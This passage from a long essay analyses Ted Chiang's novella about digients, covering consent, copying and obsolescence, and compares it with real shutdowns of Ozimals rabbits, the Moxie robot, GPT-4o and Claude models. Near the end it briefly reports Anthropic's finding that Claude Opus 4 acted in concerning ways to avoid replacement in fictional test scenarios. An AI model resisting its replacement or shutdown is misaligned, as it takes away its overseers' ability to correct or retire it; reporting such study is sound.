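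The owners continue the argument on their forum. Helen Costas says that parents don't like to think about their children having sex either. Maria Zheng calls this a false analogy, since parents can't prevent their children from becoming sexual but owners can prevent it in their digients. Derek replies that the digients didn't need charming personalities or cute faces either, but those traits made people want to spend time with them. He asks whether sexuality might also lead people to love the digients in a way that was good for the digients.

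Ana objects because Binary Desire's customers would never have to accommodate the digient, not out of distaste. She isn't opposed in principle to a sexual relationship between a human and a digient, provided each has to accommodate the other. The company would instead edit the digient's preferences and restart him until the result was perfect. She writes that the owners could also give Jax enough virtual endorphin to be happy living in a closet, but they care about him too much to do it.

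The rollbacks make this convincing. A copy that doesn't fall in love with its customer has refused him, whatever Binary Desire calls it, and the company responds by deleting the months in which it happened. It keeps trying until a copy doesn't refuse, so no refusal can last. Any member of the group can accept the offer alone, but after Ana's post nobody does for the time being.

### Marco's case

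A few days after the presentation, Derek tells Marco and Polo about the offer because he thinks they deserve to know. Marco sees nothing wrong with letting Binary Desire edit him. "All things I like now, I like because Blue Gamma made me like," he says. Derek answers that Blue Gamma made him like food without deciding which food, and Marco says this isn't very different.

The difference is one of degree, but it is large. Blue Gamma's design left so much open that even Marco and Polo turned out differently, while Binary Desire would decide whom a digient loved. But Marco has a better reply: editing is wrong only if the digient hasn't agreed to it beforehand. He proposes trying both lives, with one copy of himself becoming a corporation and another working for Binary Desire. When Derek asks if he minds being copied, Marco says that Polo is a copy of him.

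That isn't quite true, and the mistake suggests that Marco may not have thought the plan through. Polo shares Marco's genome but began life without his memories. A copy made from Marco's checkpoint would remember this conversation and everything before it, and would have as good a claim as Marco to be the one who agreed.

Marco is more careful about editing himself. He wants the freedom to change his own reward map but doesn't intend to use it, because he "might make mistake that stop self from fixing mistake." He thinks it is safe to let Binary Desire do the editing, presumably because its developers know what they are doing. But his reason for caution applies to their edits too. A copy that loved its customer wouldn't ask anyone to undo the change, however badly the customer treated it, and the company would hold the earlier checkpoints.

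### Ana's test and Derek's circle

Derek repeats the conversation to Ana, who has just quarrelled with Kyle. Kyle thinks accepting Binary Desire's offer would be much better than Ana taking the job at Polytope. Ana says there's a big difference between choosing to wear a patch and having a company impose its bonding process on a digient. Derek agrees, but asks what would change if a digient volunteered. He says nobody has grounds to object when an adult chooses InstantRapport, and asks what Jax would have to do before they respected his decision in the same way.

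Ana says that Jax would need to decide from experience. He has never had a romance or a job, and the contract would commit him to both, potentially for ever. If he had tried them first, she couldn't really object. This test is reasonable because it doesn't require Jax to agree with her, and he could pass it. But it would be expensive, because the owners would have to make their digients sexual without selling them, on top of paying for the port. Ana sees no need to hurry.

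Later, alone, Derek sees a flaw in his reasoning. Marco can't get the experience he needs while he is shut up in an almost empty world, so he will never be mature enough to accept the offer that would let him out. Derek also wonders whether he is holding Marco to the wrong standard. Marco seems comfortable being a digient and may understand his own nature better than Derek does, so it might be more respectful to accept that he isn't human.

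Marco seems to know something about himself that Derek doesn't, since the prospect of a second Marco barely troubles him. But romance and employment are as new to him as they are to Jax, and being a digient hasn't taught him about either. The circle that worries Derek shows that waiting has drawbacks, but it doesn't show that Marco is ready, because needing to be ready doesn't make him so.

The owners may also have had ways out of the circle. They could have asked for a one- or two-year licence, or for the right to visit the copies. They could have asked Binary Desire to wake an unedited Marco periodically, show him how his edited copies were living and let him withdraw his consent. The company might have refused, but it wanted these digients enough to pay for a meeting with their owners. As far as the novella shows, nobody negotiates the terms.

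### Derek signs

After Exponential turns her down, Ana sends Derek a short message, and he can tell that she is preparing to accept Polytope's job. He has already asked Chase privately whether Marco's and Polo's wish to become corporations would make them unsuitable. Part of him hoped it would, because he could then have refused with a clear conscience. But the issue that led Exponential to turn Ana down doesn't bother Binary Desire. Chase told him that customers would be free to incorporate their copies, and that she expected many to do it if they came to love the digients as much as the company hoped.

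Derek asks himself whether it is better for Marco or for Ana to have their brain chemistry altered. Ana understands better what she would be getting into. But she is a person, and however amazing he finds Marco, he values her more. He calls Marco and Polo into their robot bodies and tells Marco not to do this just to help the others, then wonders whether he believes his own advice. Marco says he still wants to. Polo agrees, and Derek signs while they watch.

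Chiang told Yeh, in *An Interview with Ted Chiang*, that he was interested in parents and children because the relationship is so unequal. He said that a parent and a child owe each other very different things, which makes it harder to work out what is fair. Derek has looked after Marco for most of Marco's life, and he now lets Marco take a risk partly to protect Ana. Marco is eager, but nobody has told him that his signature will keep Ana off a drug.

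Derek is also inconsistent about consent. He has said that nobody may object when an adult chooses the patch, and Ana is an adult who has weighed the drawbacks. He doesn't forbid her to take the job at Polytope, but he makes it pointless without asking her. Yet he defers to Marco, who understands his own choice less well than Ana understands hers. Derek could have defended his decision more simply by pointing out that Binary Desire was certain to pay for the port, while Ana might have worn the patch for three years without persuading Polytope of anything.

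Derek also gives up his chances with Ana by signing, and he knows this beforehand. He has hoped for years that she and Kyle would part, and the Polytope job would probably have caused trouble between them. Signing turns Ana against Derek instead. Wolfe counts Derek's relationship with Ana among the story's three main strands.

### Marco stays and Marco goes

Marco asks when he will go to Binary Desire. Derek explains that once the company has countersigned, they will send it a snapshot of him. The original Marco will stay with Derek and Polo and move to Real Space with the others. Derek still means to incorporate both Marco and Polo one day.

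Marco's copy will presumably wake at Binary Desire believing that it was with Derek a moment ago. Andro's copies kept looking for Talbot, and Marco's may well look for Derek and Polo until the developers have given it somebody else to love. Marco had pictured one copy going to work there, but the company can make as many from the same snapshot as it has customers for, and more that it abandons along the way. Chiang ends the novella before any of them runs.

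Ana is racing with Jax when she hears the news. She sets him to practise jumping a ravine and calls Derek, who says that Marco's arguments made sense and that he had been overly cautious. The two had disagreed before about how much to protect the digients. Some years earlier, Derek had persuaded Ana that they should do homework, because his sister, who teaches children with Down syndrome, had seen parents hold their children back by sparing them any chance of failure. Now Ana tells him that this isn't a scraped knee and that Binary Desire will be performing brain surgery on Marco. Derek says he realised it was time to let go. He doesn't tell her that he did it for her, because she would feel horribly guilty and he would rather she blamed him.

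Ana isn't comforted that the original Marco is safe with Derek. It breaks her heart to think of the ways people might use Marco without his ever realising it. This fits what she had wanted to tell Pearson, that a copy has lived the same life and matters too.

Ana has lost the friend she thought felt exactly as she did about the digients, and she wonders how well she ever knew him. She has also got what she wanted without using the patch, breaking with Kyle over the job, or taking on the biggest expense of her life. She can't call it relief, because of what was given up for it, but she admits that a huge obstacle to Jax's future is gone. She puts off telling Jax about the deal, since they would have to talk about what it means for Marco.

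While Jax drives up and down the hills, Ana imagines his future. He is a legal person with a job and an income, and he makes sacrifices for somebody he loves. People who grew up with digients accept him in a way that her own generation never could. His community of digients has enough money and skill to port itself whenever a platform shuts down. She knows he may not be capable of any of this. But if two thousand working digients split the invented $2 million bill, each would owe $1,000, and digients like Voyl could sign for it themselves. By the time Real Space goes out of date, Lolly may be a good enough programmer to do some of the work.

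## What Chiang and his critics say the story shows

Chiang wrote the novella partly as a complaint about other science fiction. In an interview with Avi Solomon for Boing Boing (2010), he says that most stories make an artificial intelligence an obedient butler, ready for work as soon as it is switched on. He thinks such stories assume two miracles. The first is software as capable as a human brain, which he allows a science fiction writer to take for granted. The second is making that software useful, a separate job that the stories skip. His example is HAL 9000, the computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *2010*, who wakes up and announces that he is ready for his first lesson. Chiang objects that a newborn baby couldn't say that, because it requires knowing English and what a lesson is. If HAL's makers could have programmed in that knowledge, he wouldn't need lessons.

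### Twenty years of effort

Erickson (2025), in *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*, records Chiang's answer to an audience member who asked about the novella fifteen years after it was published. Chiang said that it takes at least twenty years of effort to turn a human being into a competent and trustworthy servant, and that there may be no quicker way to make a person. He also doubted that anyone would do it well for pay. Only someone emotionally involved seemed likely to keep going for twenty years, he said, so people may always need something like child-rearing. He hedged most of this with "maybe" and "might", whereas Ana is sure that experience can't be compressed.

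The novella mostly supports Chiang's doubt about pay. Few of Blue Gamma's trainers wanted to keep a mascot once their salaries stopped. Polytope's managers evidently share his doubt, since they try to produce emotional involvement with a drug. Bryce Talbot is a possible counterexample, because he spent several years on VirlFriday's payroll raising an Andro that would work for anybody. But he had already trained an Andro for himself, so he was not a typical employee.

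In his story notes to the 2019 collection *Exhalation*, Chiang writes that a relationship with an AI is real if people are willing to put effort into maintaining it, not because it involves sex. People who ignore their pets whenever the pets become inconvenient lack this willingness. He thinks that individual people making this effort would be as important a milestone as legal rights for AIs. That helps to explain why he gives so much space to tutors, homework and forum arguments, and why the courts never rule on whether Voyl is a person.

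When Solomon asked whether he had read any primatology, Chiang described one of his models, Janis Carter, a graduate student who cared for a chimpanzee named Lucy. Lucy had learned sign language and lived her whole life among humans. When the research ended, her keepers couldn't find a sanctuary that would take her, so they sent her to Africa. Carter went along for what was meant to be a few weeks and stayed for years, teaching Lucy to forage, but Lucy never adapted, and died. Chiang was struck that Carter, who didn't like camping, changed her life for an animal. Ana's devotion resembles Carter's, but her task is easier in one respect, because Real Space is much like the world Jax grew up in.

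Chiang talks only briefly about obsolescence. In Locus' *Ted Chiang* (2011), he says that Isaac Asimov and other writers of the 1940s had no reason to worry about it, because something made of steel could last a long time. People now know how short a product's life is, he says, but writers still imagine robots as though nobody would ever release a new version. He criticizes this as unrealistic but doesn't blame anyone for the short lifecycles. Jax's predicament results from those short lifecycles and the years it takes to raise a mind.

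### Whether anyone should make them

In 2010 Chiang doubted that anyone would bother to create conscious software, since Google was already very useful without being conscious. He told Solomon that the most likely reason to create it was that it might be more fun than software that only imitates living things, as The Sims does. In the story, Blue Gamma bets that customers will find it more fun.

Chiang has since become more explicit about the ethics. In March 2021 the journalist Ezra Klein asked him when a computer program becomes responsible for its own actions. In the excerpt on the blog New Savanna (2021), Chiang distinguishes whether people can build machines that are moral agents from whether they will or should. He thought it entirely possible, though a very long way off. But he said people shouldn't do it, because machines would be able to suffer long before they could be moral agents,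 so anyone trying to build a moral agent would create enormous numbers of suffering machines. The *New York Times* used his comparison in its headline, "Look at How We Treat Animals," as listed in Locus' *Blinks* (2021).

Blue Gamma's breeding programme is a mild version of what he describes. Chiang compares the programme to a test kitchen that bakes endless batches of brownies in search of the perfect recipe. He never shows the rejected digients suffering, but they were awake and learning, and the company made them only to find out which ones customers would like.

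In *No, Artificial Intelligence is not conscious* (*The Atlantic*, June 2026), Chiang writes that conscious software would be so hard to create that nobody is likely to do it by accident, and that he strongly feels nobody should try. He adds that a company which thinks its product might deserve moral consideration should work out what protections to give it before relying on it for income. He doesn't trust the company to judge the matter, and points out that slave owners weren't the people to ask about the humanity of the people they enslaved. His main target is Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. In the essay's opening, quoted in Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism* (2026), he suggests that the company's real strength is anthropomorphism.

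*Ted Chiang is wildly overconfident about AI consciousness*, a reply from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, objects to Chiang's certainty that Claude has no inner experience. It argues that a mechanical description of how a program calculates can't show that the program isn't conscious, because one could describe a brain in the same way. The objection doesn't apply to the novella, where Chiang simply makes the digients conscious. It applies more to his advice not to create conscious software on purpose. That advice is enough only if people can't create it by accident, and if 80,000 Hours is right, a company might not be able to tell whether it had done so.

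Chiang told Erickson's audience that no author can control how people interpret art, and that a work with only one possible interpretation is probably bad.

### Everyday life and the market

*The Everyday Life of Artificial Intelligence* finds the characters' freedom in their daily routines. Digients gain knowledge and experience day by day, and this also produces friendship and solidarity. According to the article, the owners' commitment to one another and to their digients defies two supposedly inevitable futures, one in which artificial creatures have a short, programmed lifespan and one in which humans are subject to a superhuman intelligence.

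Much in the novella supports this. After Blue Gamma closes, its former customers write craft tools, teach each other's digients to read, and offer one another a safe island. None of this makes commercial sense, but it keeps Jax's life going for years. Solidarity can't pay for the port, however. The money comes from a sex-doll company, and Derek gets it by doing alone what the group had more or less decided not to do. The owners' cooperation explains why there are still digients to port, but the port depends on the market the owners were supposed to be resisting.

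Yaziji is gloomier about the market and puts more weight on Ana. He draws on the philosopher Byung-Chul Han, who argues that modern managers work on their employees' emotions because people act on emotions before they are fully aware of them. Polytope's drug patch is an almost literal example. Yaziji also borrows an image from Soviet scientists, who compared life under an unpredictable bureaucracy to that of a moth that darts about at random when it can't outfly a bat. In his reading, Ana is the moth. She follows instinct, loves Jax as a mother loves a son, and so escapes the logic of digital capitalism through what he calls a "retreat into the heart".

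Yaziji describes the story's repetition well. Ana loses her zoo, then Blue Gamma, then Data Earth, and the move to Real Space only postpones the next closure. But he overstates the case when he writes that attempts to overcome the digients' obsolescence fail. Ana's own attempts do fail, and she is ready to take the Polytope job when Derek's signature makes it unnecessary. Yaziji knows that Derek signs, and says that Chiang withholds the outcome. That is true of Marco's copies, but work on the port has started by the final scene.

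His account of Ana is also hard to reconcile with what she does. She consults a fundraiser, prepares demonstrations for Exponential and seriously considers a job she finds insulting, all of which take her further into the market. She also doesn't think of herself as a substitute mother. When Robyn, who is pregnant, tells her that pets and digients are only stand-ins for children, Ana is tired of hearing it. She believes that caring for animals is worthwhile in itself, and is beginning to think the same about caring for digients. Yaziji also says that the digients can't read their world and so have no creative ways to express themselves, but Jax is taking reading lessons within a year of Blue Gamma's closure and later builds his own musical instrument.

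### Animals and their owners

Gordon shares Yaziji's concern with capitalism, and describes Ana and Derek as figurative products of the company that literally produced the digients. The more useful part of her review compares digients with animals, noting that people want pets and then tire of them. She adds that Descartes could dismiss an animal's cries as mechanical squeaks, but digients' cries are harder to ignore because they speak our language.

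Chiang's interest in Lucy suggests that Gordon has found one of the story's subjects. Her point about language is less certain, because most of Blue Gamma's customers suspended their digients even though they could talk to them. Speech may even have made suspension more likely, since a digient that can say what it wants is more demanding than one that can't. Owners also don't have to hear a digient complain once they suspend it.

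Wolfe writes that Chiang avoids sentimentality about the digients but is "downright dark" about human nature, especially in what some owners are willing to do. The clown with the hammer supports this reading, although the clown was a thief and not Nyyti's owner. The owners' failings are usually much more ordinary. An early customer, Andrew Nguyen, complains that his digient doesn't respond to commands as well as other people's. Derek sees that Nguyen's avatar is a shower of gold coins with no face, and suggests one that can show expressions. Nguyen refuses because he paid good money for the coins. Derek hopes he will at least suspend the digient instead of raising it badly. Nguyen isn't cruel, but he won't change his avatar for a pet, and Blue Gamma has no safeguard against that.

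Kara.Reviews sees the human story as one about overprotection. At first Ana and Derek defend their digients against outside threats, and eventually they realise that too much protection stunts them. This describes Derek well. Ana agrees about homework, but she never accepts that the same applies to letting Marco go to Binary Desire, and Chiang ends the novella before showing whether she or Derek was right.

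The critics also disagree about the plain, summarising style. Wolfe likens its narrative voice to a corporate timeline but still finds the story moving. Gordon feels little for the human characters and thinks Chiang intended this, because some distance lets readers take the ethics more seriously. Yaziji believes the flat prose imitates the sterile digital world. T. S. Miller, who reviewed the book for Strange Horizons, finds it simply flat in places and complains that Derek's divorce takes up a single short paragraph. Miller is right about the divorce, but the style does suit the years of decline, when nothing dramatic happens and the population gradually shrinks.

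### Doubts about the premise

Miller's more serious objection is to the premise that a software creature would learn at the same rate as a child and make a child's mistakes. Young Jax says "tringle" for "triangle", and Miller asks why Jax's makers couldn't have given him an internal dictionary to check. He suspects the mistakes are there because they are endearing, and concludes that the novella works better as a fantasy about what would happen if our abandoned programs had feelings.

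In the first chapter, Blue Gamma expects most people to buy digients that can't talk yet, because teaching them is half the fun. It can also sell these digients in countries where its trainers don't speak the language. A digient with a built-in dictionary might have been possible, but it would have been a worse product. This explains Jax's early mistakes, but it doesn't show that his later development had to be slow.

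On language, events have favoured Miller. Language models now write fluent English without anyone having raised them. Chiang could reply that he was talking about competent and trustworthy people, and that he doesn't believe these models are conscious. That would be fair, but it is a smaller claim than Ana's. She thinks that every quality that makes a person more valuable than a database comes from experience, and language models have gained some of those qualities without being raised.

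Miller also complains that Chiang never decides what the digients are. They might be like clever apes, very young children or adults with learning disabilities, and our obligations would differ in each case. Chiang's characters use all three comparisons, and Derek finally wonders whether any of them fits Marco. The uncertainty is plausible, since nobody would know how to classify the first creatures of this kind. But it leaves the argument about the contract incomplete, because whether Marco may sign away a copy of himself depends almost entirely on which comparison is right.

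### What is to blame

Critics who blame the market can point to the closures, since Blue Gamma and Daesan both give up for lack of money. The WorldCat catalogue description even calls upgrades and obsolescence "inevitable in the world of software". But the private Data Earth runs without a market, and Jax is miserable there because his friends have left. He would have been just as lonely if a government or a charity had kept the old world open. The market also doesn't explain why most of the hobbyists gave up on the Xenotherians, which they had commissioned for a project of their own, not for sale. Derek had wondered early on whether purely intellectual rewards would keep people going.

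The owners' limited means matter most in the final year. Ana had rarely wished to be rich before Jax, in his borrowed robot body, tugged at her shoelace and she wanted to buy him a body of his own. If the twenty owners had been rich, they would have paid for the port, and Derek would have had no contract to sign. None of the critics treats the lack of money as the main cause, and they seem right. Most of Blue Gamma's customers could afford to keep their digients and stopped because they no longer enjoyed it. Paying for this port also would not have covered any later one.

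That leaves the decision to create and sell such beings. Wolfe comes closest to naming it when he refers to the ethics of creating sentient beings as commodities. Derek has a similar thought while reading complaints on the customer forum. He remembers a couple at a party with an eight-year-old clone, a neurotic boy growing up as a monument to his father's vanity, and thinks that even a digient deserves more respect than that.

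Chiang says the customers can't be blamed for not doing their homework, as someone who buys an unsuitable breed of dog can, because Blue Gamma itself didn't know how the digients would turn out. That excuses the customers better than it excuses Blue Gamma, which sold a hundred thousand digients before it had seen one grow up, and depended on owners continuing to enjoy them for the money to support them.

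The story gives less support to Chiang's later view that nobody should create conscious software. No character says that the digients should never have existed, and Ana, who has given up more for Jax than almost anyone, is happier for having him. Chiang told Solomon that he usually writes a story's ending first and builds toward it. If he did so here, he planned from the start to end with Ana picturing Jax's adult life and then sending him to do his homework, which would be a strange ending for a story meant to warn against making him.

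A reader can think Jax's life is well worth having and still think Blue Gamma was wrong to sell so many creatures like him without a plan for when customers lost interest. The company did take one precaution of the kind Chiang asked for in 2026 by fitting the pain circuit-breakers before launch. It took less care when it closed, leaving the owners free food software but not the source code.

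## Real closures of virtual pets, companion robots and chat models

Ozimals, a brand of virtual rabbit, made money much as Blue Gamma did, by selling food. When it closed in 2017, most owners could no longer feed their rabbits, and within three days those rabbits had fallen asleep permanently.

### Rabbits that could no longer eat

The rabbits lived in Second Life, a virtual world whose users make and sell most of what is in it. They went on sale in 2010, the year the novella came out. Owners could breed them in the hope of rare colours and sell the young, so every customer was a possible competitor. Janine Hawkins explained in Vice that most such pets need to eat so that their creators keep earning as owners breed more animals. Atlas Obscura's *Bunnies Have Gone Extinct in Second Life's Virtual World* reports that only Ozimals sold the rabbits' food, which was copy-protected.

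Owners set out feeders that held the rabbits' food. To guard against tampering, the rabbits also had to check in with a database on a web server, apparently when they used the feeder. So a meal required food and a working server. A rabbit that went 72 hours without a meal hibernated, lying still until somebody fed it. Owners could avoid this by buying an Everlasting Timepiece, which permanently removed a rabbit's need for food but made it sterile.

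While the server ran, hibernation was much like suspending a digient, because the owner could choose when to end it. Rare rabbits had once sold for tens of thousands of Linden dollars, Second Life's currency. Prices plummeted as people tried to get rid of rabbits they couldn't afford to feed, according to *Goodbye Yellow Brick Road* (2017), a post on the Second Life news blog SL Newser. Some of Ozimals' customers seem to have given up because of the price of the food, whereas Blue Gamma's did so because digients were hard work.

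On Monday 15 May 2017 the operator, who used the name Malkavyn Eldritch, received a lawyer's letter demanding an end to all use of Ozimals' intellectual property. Eldritch disagreed with the claim but couldn't afford to fight it in court, and announced on Tuesday that the databases would go offline the next morning. According to the list of consequences reprinted by Kotaku Australia, Pufflings, a newer line of round birds, would stop working. Everlasting rabbits would carry on at no cost, and all other rabbits would hibernate within 72 hours.

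Hawkins called "hibernate" a very kind word for this, because nobody was likely to revive the rabbits. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Many pet rabbits will die in Second Life on Saturday* (2017) pointed out that even owners with a large store of food couldn't use it. Derek warns the user group that a temporary suspension tends to become permanent, but he is thinking of owners who lose interest. In Second Life, suspension became permanent for owners who were still interested, because the server they needed was gone.

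Eldritch couldn't simply give the rabbits to their owners, because several parties claimed parts of them. Akimeta, a firm that had made the models and textures, said it had licensed them to a company called Ozimals LLC, which had since dissolved, and that the licence didn't cover whoever was then running the game. Edward Distelhurst, who had worked on the program, had spent six years in a legal battle over royalties he said Ozimals owed him. According to Midpage's *Amaretto Ranch Breedables v. Ozimals Inc* (2012), a digest of an earlier court ruling, two of the code's three authors had transferred some of their rights to Ozimals, but Distelhurst had kept his. Ana has an easier task with Neuroblast because she only has to persuade Blue Gamma's former owners, who control the whole engine.

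Atlas Obscura calls Eldritch the company's owner, but a BBC report, reposted in VRROOM's *Virtual Rabbits 'Culled' In Second Life*, describes a volunteer who had run the server since the company closed in 2016. If the BBC was right, the rabbits kept running for some months after their maker closed, as the digients did, before a dispute over their ownership shut them down.

Ozimals had once been on the other side of such a dispute. In 2010 it asked Second Life's operator, Linden Research, to remove a line of virtual horses made by a rival, Amaretto. The request also covered the horses' food and water, without which they would have died within 72 hours, Courthouse News reported. Amaretto sued, and in *Amaretto Ranch Breedables, LLC v. Ozimals, Inc* (2010) a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the removal. He observed that copyright in software doesn't cover what the software does.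 The first company to think of a virtual animal that needs food therefore couldn't stop others from selling one unless they had copied its program.

After Eldritch's announcement, owners had less than a day to act. The Ozimals shop gave away Everlasting Timepieces, but people who arrived shortly after midnight found the shop gone. Others shared timepieces they had collected. There was a support group and a fundraiser for Eldritch. Hathaway (2017), in *A legal dispute is going to kill all the bunnies*, reported that one user took Latte, a rabbit she had owned since 2010, on a last visit.

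One user offered to wake the sleeping rabbits by emulating the database server, that is, by writing a program that sends the replies the rabbits expect. The judge's remarks in 2010 suggest that this might have been lawful if the programmer copied nothing, although the copy protection and Akimeta's claim to the models could still have caused legal trouble. Atlas Obscura reported the offer within days of the shutdown, too early to show whether anybody succeeded.

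A Rock Paper Shotgun reader commented that the seller could have let the rabbits eat anything that met a published definition of food, so that other people could supply it. Blue Gamma does roughly this when it closes, by leaving free software for making food. This costs a closing company little, because it has stopped selling food. Eldritch's free timepieces served the same purpose, but only for owners who heard about them in time.

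### Moxie and the server at home

Moxie is a small blue robot with an expressive face, made for children aged five to ten. It cost $799, and its maker, Embodied, had autistic children particularly in mind, according to Aftermath. In December 2024 Embodied told customers that it was shutting down because an expected round of funding had fallen through at the last minute, as Gizmodo's *Moxie's $799 Robot Companion for Children Is Going to Die* reported. The robots would probably stop working within days. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) noted that parents would have to explain to their children that a beloved companion was, in effect, dying.

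Families had Moxie's body at home, but its conversations came from large language models, programs that generate text, on remote servers that Embodied paid for. Another remote program, KidFilter, checked that each conversation stayed on safe topics, and parents needed an app to manage the robot's settings, according to HotHardware's *AI Robot Maker Pulls The Plug Forcing Children To Deal With Loss*. Moxie could also play Simon Says and tell jokes, but Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* says that conversation was the part that needed a constant connection.

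Moxie's situation was almost the reverse of Jax's. Ana can run Jax's whole mind at home, but he lacks a populated world. Moxie was in the physical world, among people who wanted its company, but lost the software that let it answer them. Embodied's servers were the kind of single point of failure that *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* describes.

Embodied responded to its customers' distress with a statement, quoted by OSnews, that former members of its technical team were developing OpenMoxie, a server program that owners could run on their own computers. The chief executive, Paolo Pirjanian, also promised to release the necessary code and documentation, according to Slashdot's *Startup Set To Brick $800 Kids Robot Is Trying To Open Source It First*.

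The program was ready within about seven weeks of the first news. Embodied told customers in its *OpenMoxie Release* that its own servers would stop by 30 January. After that, a robot would work only if its owner had installed a particular update, which could take up to an hour, and had then set up OpenMoxie. Embodied no longer had support staff, so it referred questions to a Reddit forum and a TikTok video. It did not guarantee the program's security or reliability, promised no repairs, and made owners responsible for using it lawfully.

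OpenMoxie therefore gave owners a way to keep a robot running, but the notice doesn't show how many did. Embodied didn't say how many robots were in use or how many it expected to survive. Following the instructions takes someone at home who can install and maintain a server, which a child can't do. Ana, who loads Jax into a robot body by hand on the night of the breach, would have managed, but many parents who had bought a finished product probably wouldn't have tried.

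Owners also had to act before the servers stopped. A family that stored Moxie before Christmas and took it out in the spring may have missed the update. In the novella, Fitz, the digient Brauer left in storage, runs a similar risk.

OpenMoxie is a real example of the cheaper approach that nobody in the novella tries. The former staff wrote a replacement for the server and changed the robot just enough to use it, instead of rewriting the robot's software for a new platform. They worked quickly because they already knew which messages the robot and the server exchanged. They also needed no permission from another company, whereas Ana's group would have needed Viswa Media to send Real Space's sights and sounds to an outside program.

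### Whether the law could require it

Embodied published OpenMoxie voluntarily. In *What Happens When Robots Die?*, Aaron uses Moxie to argue for end-of-life standards in robotics. More than a million people signed Stop Destroying Videogames, a European citizens' initiative to make the European Union require publishers to leave the games they have sold in a working state when they end support. The organisers don't ask publishers to keep paying for servers or to give up their copyrights. The need for such a request suggests that existing law doesn't clearly impose this duty. The European Commission must reply to a successful initiative but doesn't have to propose a law.

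Such a rule, extended to pets and robots, would have helped Moxie most, since it would have made something like OpenMoxie a condition of sale instead of a favour. Even then, somebody would have had to do the work while Embodied was running out of money, so a law would probably have to make companies prepare before they got into trouble. The rule might have done little for the rabbits, because Eldritch's opponents denied that Eldritch had any right to distribute them. It would not have helped Jax. His owners already have a working copy of Data Earth, which is all the initiative asks a publisher to leave behind, but they need other people to come back to it, which no law can require.

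### GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT

OpenAI removed the language model GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, though the company was neither bankrupt nor in a legal dispute over the model. Many users liked GPT-4o's warmth, and some of those who protested its removal under the hashtag #Keep4o had relied on it as a confidant or a romantic partner. OpenAI restored the model for paying customers and promised substantial notice before removing it again, according to VentureBeat.

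The Keep4o campaign complained that OpenAI had removed GPT-4o without notice or data to justify the decision, and that the new model couldn't replace its "nuanced interaction and creative writing". It also argued that the company had violated paying users' rights to know and to choose. On its website, the campaign credits GPT-4o and similar models with helping people through lonely periods when nobody else was there.

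On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help people had missed, along with settings to adjust the tone. It acknowledged that some users would find the loss frustrating.

The group was larger than 0.1% makes it sound. For every hundred million users, that share is 100,000 people, as many as bought digients in Blue Gamma's first year. If OpenAI counted everyone who uses ChatGPT, the total included people on free accounts, who couldn't choose GPT-4o after the company restored it only for paying customers. The share among people who had the choice would then have been higher. Still, a company that wants to simplify its product has an obvious reason to drop something nearly all its customers ignore, and Viswa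 Media has no stronger reason to support Neuroblast than OpenAI had to keep GPT-4o.

Fifteen days is also much less notice than OpenAI promises programmers who use its models through the API, which lets other software send requests to the models. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI commits to at least six months' notice for most API models and three months for specialised versions. Software companies need that time to adapt their products. People who talked to GPT-4o every evening also had to adapt, but OpenAI made no such commitment to them.

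Psychologists who spoke to Fortune (2026) didn't find the attachment strange. One of them, Gerber, compared it to people's feelings for cars and houses. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, said that feeling accepted boosts people's oxytocin and dopamine, and that a chatbot could provide that acceptance when nobody else does. In Chiang's story, Polytope has to give its trainers oxytocin by patch, but people grew fond of OpenAI's model without one, and their attachment became a problem for the company when it wanted to move them to another model.

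GPT-4o's users lost something less individual than a digient. A language model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that are fixed in training and don't change during conversations. Millions of people can use the same weights at once. ChatGPT may save a person's chats and supply parts of them to the model, but the model itself doesn't grow up with that person as Jax grows up with Ana. In principle, a company could restore exactly the GPT-4o a person had known by loading the old weights and chats.

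Only OpenAI could do this, however, because it never gave the weights to its users. A digient's owner holds the checkpoint and can at least store it, while GPT-4o's users had their chat histories, which record what the model wrote but don't contain the model itself.

The model stayed available through the API for longer. OpenAI shut down one API version, chatgpt-4o-latest, on 17 February and scheduled the original May 2024 version to close on 23 October 2026. It also says that some developers may be able to keep using a model after its closing date by arranging dedicated capacity, meaning computers reserved for them. This resembles the private Data Earth, except that OpenAI keeps the software and the customer rents it.

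### Anthropic's promise to keep the weights

Anthropic published its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) three months before GPT-4o's final withdrawal. The company promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily itself for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and record its answers, though it didn't promise to act on them.

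Anthropic gave four reasons. Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable. Researchers can learn from old models. Models might also have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which the company called its most speculative reason. Finally, some Claude models had behaved badly in fictional test scenarios when they faced replacement. Claude Opus 4 mostly argued for its survival by ethical means, but when the scenario allowed no ethical means, it behaved in ways Anthropic calls concerning.

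Storing weights is cheap, as storing a digient is, but running models for the public is not, and Anthropic says that the cost and complexity grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it offers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the promise as going beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies, but said much more remained to be done, especially to preserve some form of access. His objection is close to Derek's on the forum. A saved model that nobody runs is safe from deletion, but people who want to talk to it can't, and they may forget about it.

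Anthropic has since gone further for one model. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but said in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that paying subscribers could keep using it and programmers could apply for access. It chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers were fond of it. The model's interview answers had included a wish to keep sharing its thoughts, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter, where staff review and post its essays. Anthropic said it wasn't committing to do the same for other models.

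According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic retired seven more models on its own API between February and November 2026, ending with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. They include Opus 4, the model from the shutdown tests. Opus 4.5 is due to follow on 22 January 2027. Requests to a retired model fail, though some cloud companies that offer Claude set their own retirement dates. Anthropic gives programmers at least 60 days' notice and hopes to make past models available again at some point.

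Anthropic's promise to keep its models' weights lasts at least as long as the company does. That covers a model that has become unprofitable, but it leaves open who would look after the weights if Anthropic failed. In Chiang's novella, Blue Gamma's closure put Neuroblast's code out of its users' reach for years. Anthropic could hardly leave its weights on a public server, as Embodied did with OpenMoxie, because anyone could then try to remove a model's safeguards, much as the griefer in Data Earth switches off Nyyti's pain circuit-breakers. It could name a trustee in advance, such as a university or a public archive, to take charge of the weights.

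### Who held what

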